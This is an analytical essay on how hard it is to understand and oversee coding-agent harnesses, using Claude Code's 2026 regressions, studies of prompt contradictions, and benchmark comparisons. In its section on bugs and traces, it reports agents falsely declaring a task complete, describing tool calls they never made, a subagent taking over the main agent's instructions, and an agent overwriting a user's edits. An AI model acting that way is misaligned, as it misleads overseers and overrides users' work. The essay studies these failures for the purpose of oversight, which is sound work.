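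The project was changing quickly, and the counts probably cover different files. VirtusLab also puts the whole codebase at roughly 35,000 tokens. At ten tokens a line, a typical rate for such code, that would be 3,500 lines, so the figure of 500 must cover only the central logic. A safety case that quotes a line count should name the version and the files counted.

None of these counts includes the software that does the agent's work. In the design that VirtusLab examined, NanoClaw passes each message to Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit that runs inside the container. Barbaste and colleagues describe the kit as "Claude Code as a library", and the fork's documentation likewise says that owners are running Claude Code directly. The same study puts Claude Code at 500,000 lines or more, which makes it at least as big as OpenClaw, the program whose size drove Cohen to write NanoClaw. An owner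 who has read all 4,844 lines has read about 1% of the code that turns a message into an action.

Cohen's security argument still mostly holds, because the container limits which files the engine can reach whether or not anyone has read the engine. But the claim that an owner can understand the whole system doesn't hold, because the owner can list the folders the container exposes and record what the engine sends to the model, but can't list what the engine might do in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

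Owners can now choose other engines. NanoCo, the company that maintains NanoClaw, offers Codex during setup and lets owners add OpenCode later. OpenCode's source is public, so an owner who chose it could in principle read all the code down to the model. It has about 500,000 lines, three-fifths of which draw its screens and connect its apps. Reading the remaining 200,000 or so would take 1,000 hours at 200 lines an hour. Hardly any owner will do that, but an outside reviewer could, whereas nobody can review a closed engine this way.

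### A payments company's coding agent

Suppose a payments company has finished the inventory for its coding agent's safety case. It then marks the items that can change the live payment system or determine what is allowed.

| Item | Number | Can change production or decide what is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Subagent prompts | 3 | 0 |
| Tools | 18 | 5 |
| Hooks | 6 | 6 |
| Instruction files | 2 | 0 |
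| Memory file | 1 | 0 |
| Permission file | 1 | 1 |
| **Total items** | **32** | **12** |
| **Pairs that could interact** | **496** | **66** |

The last row comes from the formula n(n − 1)/2. Each of n items can pair with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. The formula gives 496 pairs for the full set of 32 items and 66 for the smaller set of 12. If an engineer needed ten minutes to decide whether two items affect each other, checking every pair would take about 83 hours for the full set and 11 for the smaller one.

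Most of the 496 pairs will be harmless. A tool that searches the documentation and a hook that blocks deployments on Fridays have little to do with each other. But checking only the 66 pairs among the 12 critical items could miss problems in the 240 pairs that join a critical item to one of the other 20. For example, a subagent's prompt might tell it to deploy, and the rule in the permission file that requires approval might not apply to subagents. An instruction file might recommend a script that does the same job as a tool the rules block.

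The 66 pairs are the right place to start, but they are enough only if tests show that the other 20 items can't bypass the 12. Otherwise the company has 306 pairs to check, which would take 51 hours. That is reasonable for a system that can move customers' money. Checking all 306 pairs still wouldn't cover contradictions within a single prompt, or faults that need three items at once, and there are 4,960 possible sets of three.

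The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. A programmer who connected the Playwright server to test the company's website would add 21 tools, bringing the total to 53 items and nearly tripling the number of pairs to 1,378. If the programmer wanted only the screenshot tool, blocking the other 20 in the permission file would take a minute and make most of the new pairs irrelevant.

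### When the list goes out of date

Barbaste and colleagues compared their April 2026 copies of eight harnesses with the July versions. In one quarter, Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million, and Mistral Vibe from 35,600 to 63,000. OpenHands was reorganised around a software kit. Aider, which volunteers now maintain, received only 18 changes.

They conclude that inventory claims, such as the number of tools, "decay in weeks", while claims about structure, such as how the loop works, have lasted. Operators' knowledge probably ages the same way, so someone who learned last year how hooks work would only need to check which hooks are present now. Knowledge of structure can also go out of date, since three of the study's roughly twelve general observations from April needed substantial revision by July.

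Rules can also move from one part of the harness to another. Newer Codex prompts no longer contain the instruction not to commit code, because OpenAI replaced it with a feature flag. An operator who compared only the prompts, rather than the whole inventories, might wrongly conclude that the agent was now free to commit.

Claude Code's version number went from 2.1.241 on 23 August 2026 to 2.1.322 on 12 November, or 81 steps in 81 days. Soldani found that Anthropic added 41 pages to the product's documentation and removed 29 over the same period, leaving 203. If every new version required a new inventory, the payments company would need one almost daily. It could instead stay on one version and move to a newer one each month, after checking it. That would not delay changes that a vendor makes on its own server.

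Some harnesses change without a new release. Hermes has a background agent that writes new skills from tasks it has completed and edits old ones. Codex's background agent does something similar with long-term memory. The version of NanoClaw that VirtusLab examined had no configuration files, so an owner who wanted the assistant to answer to a different name asked Claude to rewrite the program. VirtusLab also reports that its own assistant can rework its functions for later sessions. VirtusLab wanted a proper log of the agent's actions, because investigating a problem meant asking Claude what had happened.

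In such a system, the agent writes part of its own harness, so an operator who understood the harness on Monday may not understand it on Friday, even though nobody has installed, updated or configured anything. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, handles this better for skills. A subagent reads past sessions and drafts changes, which wait in an inbox for a person to review.

The payments company could keep its list current with two routine checks. Each morning it would send a standard request, record it, and compare hashes of the system prompt and each tool description with those from the day before. It should hash these parts separately because the request also contains things like the date, which would change a single overall hash every day. For the second check, Claude Code can export a log of permission decisions, plugin loads and new server connections, with an identifier that links each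 event to the instruction behind it. An alert on plugin loads would catch most casual additions.

Four kinds of event should then reopen the inventory:

- The company changes the model or moves to a new version of the harness.
- Someone adds a plugin, a skill or a tool server.
- Anyone, including the agent, alters one of the 12 critical items.
- The morning check finds new text in a prompt or tool description, and nobody at the company put it there.

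The amount of rechecking depends on what changed. If one hook changes, the company has to recheck the 31 pairs that include it, which takes about five hours. A new model requires rechecking everything, since it may respond differently to the same prompts and descriptions. The memory file is harder to keep checked because the agent may add to it every day. The company could have a person approve each addition, as Gemini CLI's users do with skills, or turn memory off and accept having to tell the agent some things twice.

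## Checking whether complexity is hiding failures

An up-to-date inventory shows what has changed in an agent, but not whether the change caused any harm. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that degraded Claude Code, and it took weeks to work out why users were complaining. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's own account, is unusually frank about what its engineers and tests missed.

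### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

Claude Code's reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model writes out before it acts. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. A dialog box announced the change, and later versions showed the current setting at startup, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, after users said they preferred the better results and would choose lower effort themselves for simple jobs.

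The second change involved the cache, a processed copy of recent context that Anthropic's servers keep so that the next call takes less computation. The servers discard the copy after a period of inactivity and have to process the whole context again when a programmer returns to a session after more than an hour. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to reduce this processing by deleting the model's older reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of a bug, the deletion happened again on every later turn.

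Suppose a programmer resumes work with an agent after lunch, and the agent decides to leave a function alone because another program depends on it. A few turns later, the bug has deleted that reasoning from the agent's context. The agent can still see its edits and tool calls, but not why it made them. If the programmer sends a message while the agent is using a tool, the agent loses even the reasoning behind its current step. Users reported that the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the same bug explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast, since each deletion also invalidated the cache. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

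On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To shorten its output, the company added a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, no more than 100 in a final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

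### Why the causes were hard to find

Different users ran into different faults. The lower default lasted 34 days and reached everyone who had not changed the setting on the two models it applied to. The caching bug lasted 15 days and affected only sessions that had sat idle for an hour. The word limit lasted four days. Someone who never took long breaks might have had no trouble in late March with an agent that a colleague found unusable. Together, the complaints looked like a vague and patchy decline, and in early March Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

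Anthropic's engineers then failed to reproduce the problems. Many staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also made the caching bug harder to find. One was a message-queuing experiment that ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tried the public build didn't see it either.

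The bug also spanned three systems: the code in Claude Code that manages context, the service that programs use to call the model, and the model's reasoning feature. Anthropic meant to send one request to delete old reasoning, but the software kept sending it, and any single request looks correct by itself. The change got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and daily use by staff. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

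Outsiders had even less information. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. After Anthropic explained the decline, Willison (2026) noted that the complaints had been justified and that the faults were in the harness, not the models.

During the investigation, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the original job because the investigators already knew which changes to submit. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless changes the same reviewer would have flagged.

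The company has since given its code reviewer access to more repositories and asked more of its staff to use the public build. Every change to the system prompt must now go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might make the agent less capable also get a trial period and a gradual release. Most of these remedies improve testing and review, and none requires any one person to understand more of the harness.

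Complexity hid these faults, as supporters of a comprehension requirement would expect. However, the reviewers who missed them and approved the change had the full source code, knew the design and were paid to review it. An operator who had passed an examination on every layer would have had less access and less time than those reviewers.

### An outside audit

Some users tried to prove the decline with their own records. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, whom vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* identifies as a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a report on Claude Code's public issue tracker. It covered 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the report showed that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first and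 that its reasoning had become shallower.

InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for Anthropic's three causes, though it notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim. The dates fit badly, because Laurenzo's title blames "the Feb updates" and the earliest of the three changes came in March.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, offered two other explanations. On 9 February Anthropic had begun letting the model set the length of its reasoning. Claude Code had also stopped showing reasoning to users by default, and saved transcripts no longer contained it in full, so an analysis of them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This is a good objection to the audit's figures on reasoning depth, but it doesn't apply to the shift towards editing first, which an analyst can count from tool calls. Another commenter quoted a passage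 from the report describing it as the work of Claude Opus 4.6, so the model being audited had apparently done much of the analysis.

The audit was possible only because somebody had kept the logs. A commenter who claimed to have written the report said that Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days by default, and that anyone who hadn't changed this setting had "only memories to go off of". An organisation that wants to compare this month's agent with last quarter's has to change the setting before anything goes wrong.

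A user of pi, Zechner's minimal agent, made a different comparison in the same discussion. Their harness had barely changed since December, yet they found Claude models "unusable in the past month", so they concluded that the harness was not the cause. Anthropic says that direct access to its models, which a harness like pi relies on, was never affected. Because the harness was small and stable, the user could rule out changes on their own machine, but they couldn't tell whether the provider had changed something or their own expectations had risen.

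### Which version would have helped?

No customer could have met a requirement to understand the whole stack, because Claude Code's source is closed. Reading all of NanoClaw would not have helped, because the faults also affected the Agent SDK beneath it. Anthropic's engineers could read all the code, and the bug still got through. Being able to explain what a layer is supposed to do does not protect an operator when the layer behaves differently.

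The team version seems more likely to have caught the problem, since it requires someone to answer for each interface. A person responsible for the link between context management and the model service might have asked what the harness sends on the second turn after a break. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company lacked such a person, only that several reviewers missed the problem. The critical-parts version probably would not have covered the caching change, because the change was meant to save money and time, and few analysts would have listed it among the layers that can cause serious harm.

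Users noticed the decline through the agent's behaviour, and Anthropic says that people who sent reports or posted examples it could reproduce made the repairs possible. That favours the behavioural version, provided the tests include unusual conditions. For example, an operator could leave a session idle for two hours, resume it, have the agent make an edit, and ask several turns later why it made that edit. This test would probably have exposed the caching bug in a morning. Few people would have thought of it before the bug, but anyone who knew that the harness treats idle sessions differently would have had a reason to try it.

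The payments company's morning comparison of prompts would have caught the word limit as soon as the new version arrived, but it wouldn't have shown whether the limit did any harm. It would have missed the lower effort setting unless it compared that too. It would also have missed the caching bug every day, because it uses fresh requests and the bug appears only after a session has been idle for an hour. The company should therefore record the effort setting and add a weekly request from an idle session. Saved requests can also settle disputes. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who reported finding the word limit still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had been removed, and a saved copy of the request would show who was right.

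These were failures of quality, and nobody has reported that the three changes disabled a permission rule or let an agent out of a sandbox, so they bear on safety only by analogy. The analogy is closest where a safety case relies on the agent remembering something, such as its reason for leaving a live database alone. It is weaker for controls that software enforces, because a team can test whether a rule blocks a command far more easily than it can measure whether an agent has become 3% worse at programming. But users are less likely to notice a broken rule. Thousands of people noticed that Claude Code had become worse because they used it every day, whereas a rule that has stopped blocking deployments has no visible effect until an agent tries to deploy, which is too late for a complaint to help.

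### Contradictions in plain sight

A single line of English can do measurable damage, as the word limit did. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) looked for conflicting lines in the system prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The work dates from March 2026, and Mason corrected parts of it in October.

Mason divided the Claude Code prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each one by subject and by whether it commanded, forbade, advised or informed. Five rules defined the conflicts to look for. Checking every combination of two blocks against every rule would have taken about 15,680 evaluations. Mason cut this to between 100 and 200 by comparing only blocks that shared a subject or had opposing commands. The payments company could use the same shortcut on its 306 pairs.

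The search found 21 problems:

- Four were direct contradictions. The general instructions told the model always to use a to-do list tool called TodoWrite, while the instructions for saving code changes told it never to.
- Thirteen were overlaps, where the prompt stated a rule two or three times in slightly different words. They agreed with each other, but an editor who changed one copy might forget the rest.
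- Two were unclear priorities, such as general advice to run steps in parallel alongside a workflow that fixed their order.
- Two were hidden dependencies. In planning mode, for example, the prompt restricted the file-editing tools, while a general rule forbade using the command line for the same job, so the agent had no permitted way to edit a file.

Mason judges that simple checks of the text, with no AI involved, could detect 20 of the 21 patterns. The exception is the planning-mode problem, which requires a reader to work out what several distant passages mean together. If Mason is right, the vendor could remove most contradictions before release, and no operator would have to study them. The figure is tentative, because one person labelled all 21 patterns and nobody has scored the method against an independent reader's list. Mason's own tool also uses a language model to check for overlaps,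 the largest group.

In a second search, Mason gave each prompt to several language models in turn and asked them to note anything interesting. Each model also received the earlier models' notes and an instruction not to repeat them. The models produced 116 findings on Claude Code, 15 on Codex and 21 on Gemini CLI, for 27 US cents in total.

The longest prompt was five times as long as the Codex prompt, and ten models read it, compared with two for Codex and three for Gemini CLI. Given these differences, it was not necessarily the least coherent prompt.

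| System prompt | Lines | Models that read it | Findings | Findings per 100 lines | Per 100 lines, first two models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,490 | 10 | 116 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Codex | 298 | 2 | 15 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 245 | 3 | 21 | 8.6 | 6.9 |

Gemini CLI's short prompt has slightly more findings per line than Claude Code's. If only the first two models are counted for each prompt, Claude Code's has the fewest findings per line. This comparison is crude too, because the models differed and any reader reports a limited number of points in one sitting. But it leaves little reason to think that the biggest prompt was unusually bad for its size.

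Researchers have had the same difficulty with conventional software. In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*, El Emam and colleagues (2001) studied a large telecommunications program. Several complexity measures seemed to predict which units of code would have faults, but none did after the researchers controlled for size. Others have since disputed the statistical method. If the result holds for harnesses, a tangled harness of 50,000 lines may have no more faults than a tidy one of the same length. Assessors would then learn more from the number of lines that can affect a safety claim than from any complexity score.

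### Do contradictions change what the agent does?

Nobody knows how many of the 152 findings in the second search are real. Mason claimed in the first version that human review and agreement between models guarded against invented findings. The October correction withdraws both claims because Mason had recorded no verdicts on individual findings, and the models had been told not to repeat earlier findings, which ruled out agreement between them.

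Arbiter also examines only text. One of its most alarming findings concerns Gemini CLI, which lets users save preferences but summarises long sessions in a format that has no place for them. Mason concludes that the summary must delete the preferences. That follows from the prompt, but the harness might reload the preferences from elsewhere, as Claude Code does with its instruction file. Only a trial would show whether Gemini CLI does this.

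Mason (2026) measured behaviour in a follow-up, *Imperative Interference*. Mason selected the 22 of the same 56 blocks that could be removed without breaking the tools or the security policy. Each block had a test, which was a user message that would show whether the model obeyed that block. Mason removed one block at a time and ran the tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

In English, removing any of the 22 blocks made the model follow its instructions less well overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by 0.14 without the block that forbids time estimates, and by 0.09 without one that repeats the advice to use TodoWrite. Each block has only one of the 22 tests, so failing that test completely could lower the average by no more than about 0.045. The larger drops mean that these two blocks also helped the model follow other instructions, even though a reviewer might have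 deleted the repeated advice as clutter.

The effect of the contradiction over TodoWrite also varied with the model and the language of the prompt. With the English prompt, Haiku handled the restriction on saving code changes correctly every time, and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 failed every time. With a Mandarin translation, the results were exactly reversed. Someone who had found the contradiction by reading the prompt could not have predicted which model would fail. This is another reason to recheck the whole inventory when a company changes its model.

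The study is small. Mason ran each test three times, used a machine translation that no native speaker had checked, and in some tests let the model grade its own answers. The experiments on removing blocks used only Haiku. The results show that counting contradictions is not the same as measuring risk, but they don't show how a much stronger model would behave or whether an agent would do anything harmful over a long task.

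### Bugs that need both the model and the harness

Most harness bugs are easy to notice. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classifies 3,864 bugs that users reported in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Errors in configuration or in the connections between components caused 37% of them, the largest share. Users mostly saw failed calls to outside services, trouble with the terminal, or commands that didn't run. An operator can see that a command has failed without understanding the harness. Only 66 of the bugs (1.7%) concerned security, but public issue trackers miss many security bugs because researchers often report them privately.

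Bugs are more worrying when they leave no error message. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that occur only when code mishandles a particular response from the model. They read 3,037 well-discussed reports from Codex, Gemini CLI and the agent-building kits LangChain and CrewAI, and found 255 such bugs, about one report in twelve. In 108 of these, the agent seemed to be working normally but the result was wrong.

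In one failure, Codex had edited several files of a Java program when the harness compacted the conversation. The summary left out the edits, so the agent wrote a new plan as if it had just started and waited for the user. In another, the agent described starting the program, opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting a request, but it had no access to those tools and the harness had no record of any such calls. A user could discover the first failure by comparing the chat with the files, and the second by comparing the agent's account with the log of tool calls, without knowing the source code. Reading the source would not have revealed either failure in advance, because each depended on what the model happened to write.

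Silent errors made up 68% of these bugs in Codex and 11% in LangChain, where most failures were crashes. A finished product often catches malformed output that would crash a simpler toolkit, and Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that Codex also benefits from having a model and harness designed for each other. If so, good engineering removes many of the obvious failures and leaves the silent ones. We can't tell from these percentages whether Codex has more silent errors in total, and all the counts leave out errors that no user noticed.

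The harness also determines how a failure looks. When a model gives a tool a badly formed instruction, LangChain usually crashes, CrewAI often prints a raw error, and Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model, which may then retry repeatedly. It takes a minute to teach operators which of these to expect, and those who know can recognise the problem sooner.

Subagents add their own versions of these problems. In one Codex report, the main agent started a subagent and gave it a copy of the whole conversation, with a note at the end saying that the next message was the subagent's task. The subagent ignored the note, took the main agent's instructions as its own and tried to start more subagents. The copied conversation and the note were both reasonable to send, and the failure came from how the model read them together. An expert on the prompt and an expert on orchestration could therefore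 each have approved their part.

Delegation can also hide which model did the work. InfoQ reports that users complained Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. One user pointed out that a person working interactively notices poor work quickly, while an automated process may run three more tasks on top of it before anyone notices. In a safety case, tests of the main model don't cover work that the harness gives to another model, so the trace should record which model produced each step.

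Even when users find one of these bugs, they may not get it fixed. In two-thirds of the 255 cases, users either wrote a change to the harness or blamed the harness for the problem. Developers accepted a change to the harness in 24% of cases and blamed the model in another 15%. One user complained that Codex overwrote their edits without asking, and proposed that the harness check whether a file had changed before writing to it. A developer at OpenAI replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". An operator in that position understands the fault but can't remove it, so the safety case needs another protection, such as a backup or a separate copy of the files for the agent to work on.

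### From a trace to the faulty file

After a failure, an investigator usually starts with the trace. In ordinary software, an error report often names the line of code that failed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* that an agent's trace seldom does. Each step results from the model's response to a context built from several prompts, settings and pieces of code, and the trace doesn't record what each one contributed.

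They illustrate this with an agent that had to request a payment through an app. The agent read the app's instructions, which required the recipient's email address, and then sent a request without one. The app rejected the request, but the code around the call caught the error and marked the step as a success. Another part of the harness treated that mark as proof of progress and let the agent declare the task complete.

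The trace ends with a false declaration of success, and an investigator who stopped there would blame the model for lying. The step before it shows a successful call. But one part of the harness code hid the error, and another accepted a success mark without checking that a payment request existed. To find these faults, the investigator has to follow the missing email address back through the steps and work out which file produced each step.

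Chen, Wang and colleagues built a system called HarnessFix that does this with language models. They tested it on 80 failed runs, 20 from each of four sets of benchmark tasks, after three people had identified the responsible step and file in each. With only the raw trace, HarnessFix found the right step in 55% of runs and the right file or other component in 50%. Adding links that showed where each piece of information came from raised the share of correct components to 65%, and adding links that showed why the harness moved from one step to the next raised it to 72.5%. With a full map from steps to files, it reached 81.3%. Earlier methods typically identify the right step in 45 to 52% of cases, although they were tested on different failures.

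With the map, the system got about 25 more of the 80 answers right, but it still missed 15. These results are for GPT-5 mini, a small language model, and a skilled engineer might do better from the raw trace. Still, they suggest that an assessor should ask a team to show it can get from a step in the trace to the file behind it, because a complete trace alone is not enough evidence that the team can diagnose a failure. A customer of Claude Code can do this for its own hooks and instruction files, but not for the vendor's code.

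Some traces lack enough information from the start. In the same project, the researchers examined about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents, and 45% of the records concerned the harness. They divided the harness into seven layers and found flaws in all of them. Twenty-nine of the 30 agents had flaws in the code that handles tools, in the code that controls the order of steps, and in the code that records what the agent does. Flaws in the recording code matter most to a safety case because they can make a failed run look successful.

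People who supervise agents also need to know which signs are weak evidence of success. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed attempts by three coding agents to fix real bugs. Even in failed attempts, the agents had changed the right files 72 to 81% of the time, so a supervisor who sees an agent open the correct file learns almost nothing about whether the repair will work. Failed attempts tended to be longer. An alert on unusually long runs would take little effort and catch some of them, but it would miss the Codex session that lost its edits in compaction, because that session stopped too early.

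## Weighing what the extra layers contribute

Removing part of a harness leaves operators with less to understand, but it may also make the agent worse at its work. The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of AI's progress on real-world work to Claude Code and Codex, more than to better models. If that is right, a comprehension requirement that pushed organisations towards small harnesses would make their agents much worse at that work.

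### Small and large harnesses compared

The post criticises METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, for testing every model in METR's own harness. METR replied in the comments that it had also tested Claude Code and Codex, and its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives the results. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes about half the time.

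METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where subagents give advice, propose several actions and rate them, and the harness carries out the highest-rated one. METR resampled its results many times to estimate how much chance affected them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

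Only the first of these comparisons compares a simple harness with an elaborate one, since Triframe calls more subagents than Codex does. Both commercial products are also designed for use with a person at the keyboard. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to commit its changes, even though there was no user to respond. The test therefore doesn't measure how much these harnesses help a programmer who is watching.

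Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, gave agents 82 tasks that a research intern might do. With Claude Opus 4.7, mini-SWE-agent completed 68.3% of them (56 tasks), Hermes 64.6% (53) and Claude Code 62.2% (51), though chance alone could move each score by about five points. Mini-SWE-agent also beat Claude Code with the three other models that both harnesses ran, once by less than a point. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra features distract strong models. That is plausible, but nearly all the tasks took under ten minutes, so features for long jobs had little chance to help. Claude Code, the larger harness, did catch something the others missed, though only with Opus 4.7. It noticed that the results in a submitted manuscript all ended in the same digits, a sign that somebody had made them up.

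Zechner tested his minimal agent, pi, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through the command line. He ran it with Opus 4.5, with five attempts at each task, and submitted the results to the public leaderboard. He takes pi's ranking as evidence that a minimal harness can do as well as a large one, but warns that benchmarks don't represent real work. Other agents on the leaderboard, including Codex and Cursor, ran with their own preferred models, so the ranking can't separate the harness's effect from the model's.

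Zechner also points out that Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own minimal agent, placed well. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker result on the same benchmark, with Terminus 2 scoring 62.9% and Codex 71.9%. But a harness with only a command-line tool scored 69.7%, and OpenCode, which has half a million lines of code, scored 47.2%. Neither larger nor smaller harnesses consistently scored higher.

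*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest gaps. Starace registered the design and predictions before collecting the data. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace tested five models on 139 of these questions, giving each model three attempts per question in each of three harnesses. The first was ReAct. In the second, a planner divided up the task, an actor carried out the steps and a rater reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out in a fresh context. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst harness, excluding attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service.

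| Model | Gap on easier questions (points) | Gap on harder questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among the three Claude models, this held for the easier questions but not for the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest, had the widest gap between harnesses, answering 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. So the gaps do not reliably shrink as models improve, although they were small for GPT-5.5.

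Part of the 28 points may not come from structure. The ReAct harness had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. In a regression across both levels, the two structured harnesses had nearly the same advantage for Opus, so almost all of the gap is between them and the harness with different tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so a written plan may have supplied thinking that the model would normally do itself.

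The structured harnesses also gave supervisors less to read. On the harder questions, agents made an average of 22 tool calls with ReAct, 8.8 with the planner, actor and rater, and 6.4 with the plan written in advance. A more complicated harness can therefore produce a simpler trace, which matters to operators who read traces but not the source code. Agents in the structured harnesses also recovered more often after a tool error.

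Other work on frontier models supports the view that a score depends on both the model and the harness. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a study of 66 model-harness combinations in which the ranking of the models reversed when the harness changed. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than any in these tests, so an organisation can't assume that the measured gaps apply to the agent it runs now.

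### Which layers raise the score

Lin and colleagues let AI agents improve a harness, starting with a single command-line tool and the model GPT-5.4. In each round, one agent attempted the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a second used the traces to work out why attempts had failed, and a third edited the harness. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%. The researchers then added each new layer by itself to the original harness to measure how much it contributed.

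| Added to the original harness | What it consisted of | Score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One command-line tool | 69.7% | |
| Long-term memory | 12 lessons about awkward cases | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | A 1,364-line command tool that shows hints from nearby files | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware | Code that forces a final check before the agent stops | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | −2.3 |
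| All four | | 77.0% | +7.3 |

With 89 tasks, a change of 2.2 points is about two tasks, so the ranking of the smaller effects is uncertain. The loss from the system prompt doesn't show that prompts are useless, because some of its rules relied on the other three layers. The most valuable layer was also among the easiest to understand. An operator could read its twelve lessons in a few minutes but would need most of a working day for the command tool.

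The three layers that helped gained a total of 11.1 points when added separately, but all four layers together gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone reached 63.3%, ten points more than the complete set. Memory, middleware and the prompt all led the agent to check its work before finishing, and on long tasks it used up its steps on repeated checks. Each layer looks sensible on its own, so an organisation has to test them together to find this kind of problem.

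The agent that edited the harness also had to predict which tasks each change would fix and which it would break. About a third of its predicted fixes were correct, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. It foresaw only 11% of the tasks that broke, about twice the random rate, even though it had the full harness and detailed reports on every failure and could give a reason for each edit. A human engineer might do better, although several human reviewers missed Claude Code's caching bug. Explaining why a layer should help is easier than predicting its other effects, so a comprehension requirement that tests only explanations would not show whether operators can predict those effects.

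### When layers pay

Weaker models usually gain more from a harness. When Lin and colleagues ran the finished harness unchanged on other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.1. GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 points at reasoning settings other than the one used to develop the harness.

Routine work makes the effect larger, because a developer can write the procedure down once. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews equipment requests and keeps each department within its budget. In a general-purpose harness, a small open model got 75.0% right and a frontier model got 97.3%. With an adapted harness that had a fixed plan, fewer tools and a hook that blocked duplicate messages, the small model scored 98.3% at 8% of the frontier model's cost. Adapted harnesses significantly improved results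 in 16 of the 21 pairings of seven business tasks with three small models. Yang and colleagues observe that frontier models often do well in a general-purpose harness.

With the smallest models, the harness can determine whether the work gets done at all. Wang and Huang tested a model with about two billion parameters on 18 tasks that each required producing a file. It scored 0.821 out of 1 in their own harness and 0.271 in the best of three others, where it often stopped early or never started. But layers can't supply ability that the model lacks. Yang and colleagues found that the more capable small models gained the most, and Starace found that Haiku's accuracy on easier questions fell to 22.6% in the harness that made it plan everything in advance.

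Extra layers are also useful for searching for many things at once. Willison quotes Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research system, in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 sent out subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. The system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal evaluation. When both were asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the system found the answers by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

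The multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from using more tokens, and a single agent given the same number would have been a fairer comparison. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* notes that the design works less well when the parts of a task depend closely on each other, as they do in coding.

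### Layers that go out of date

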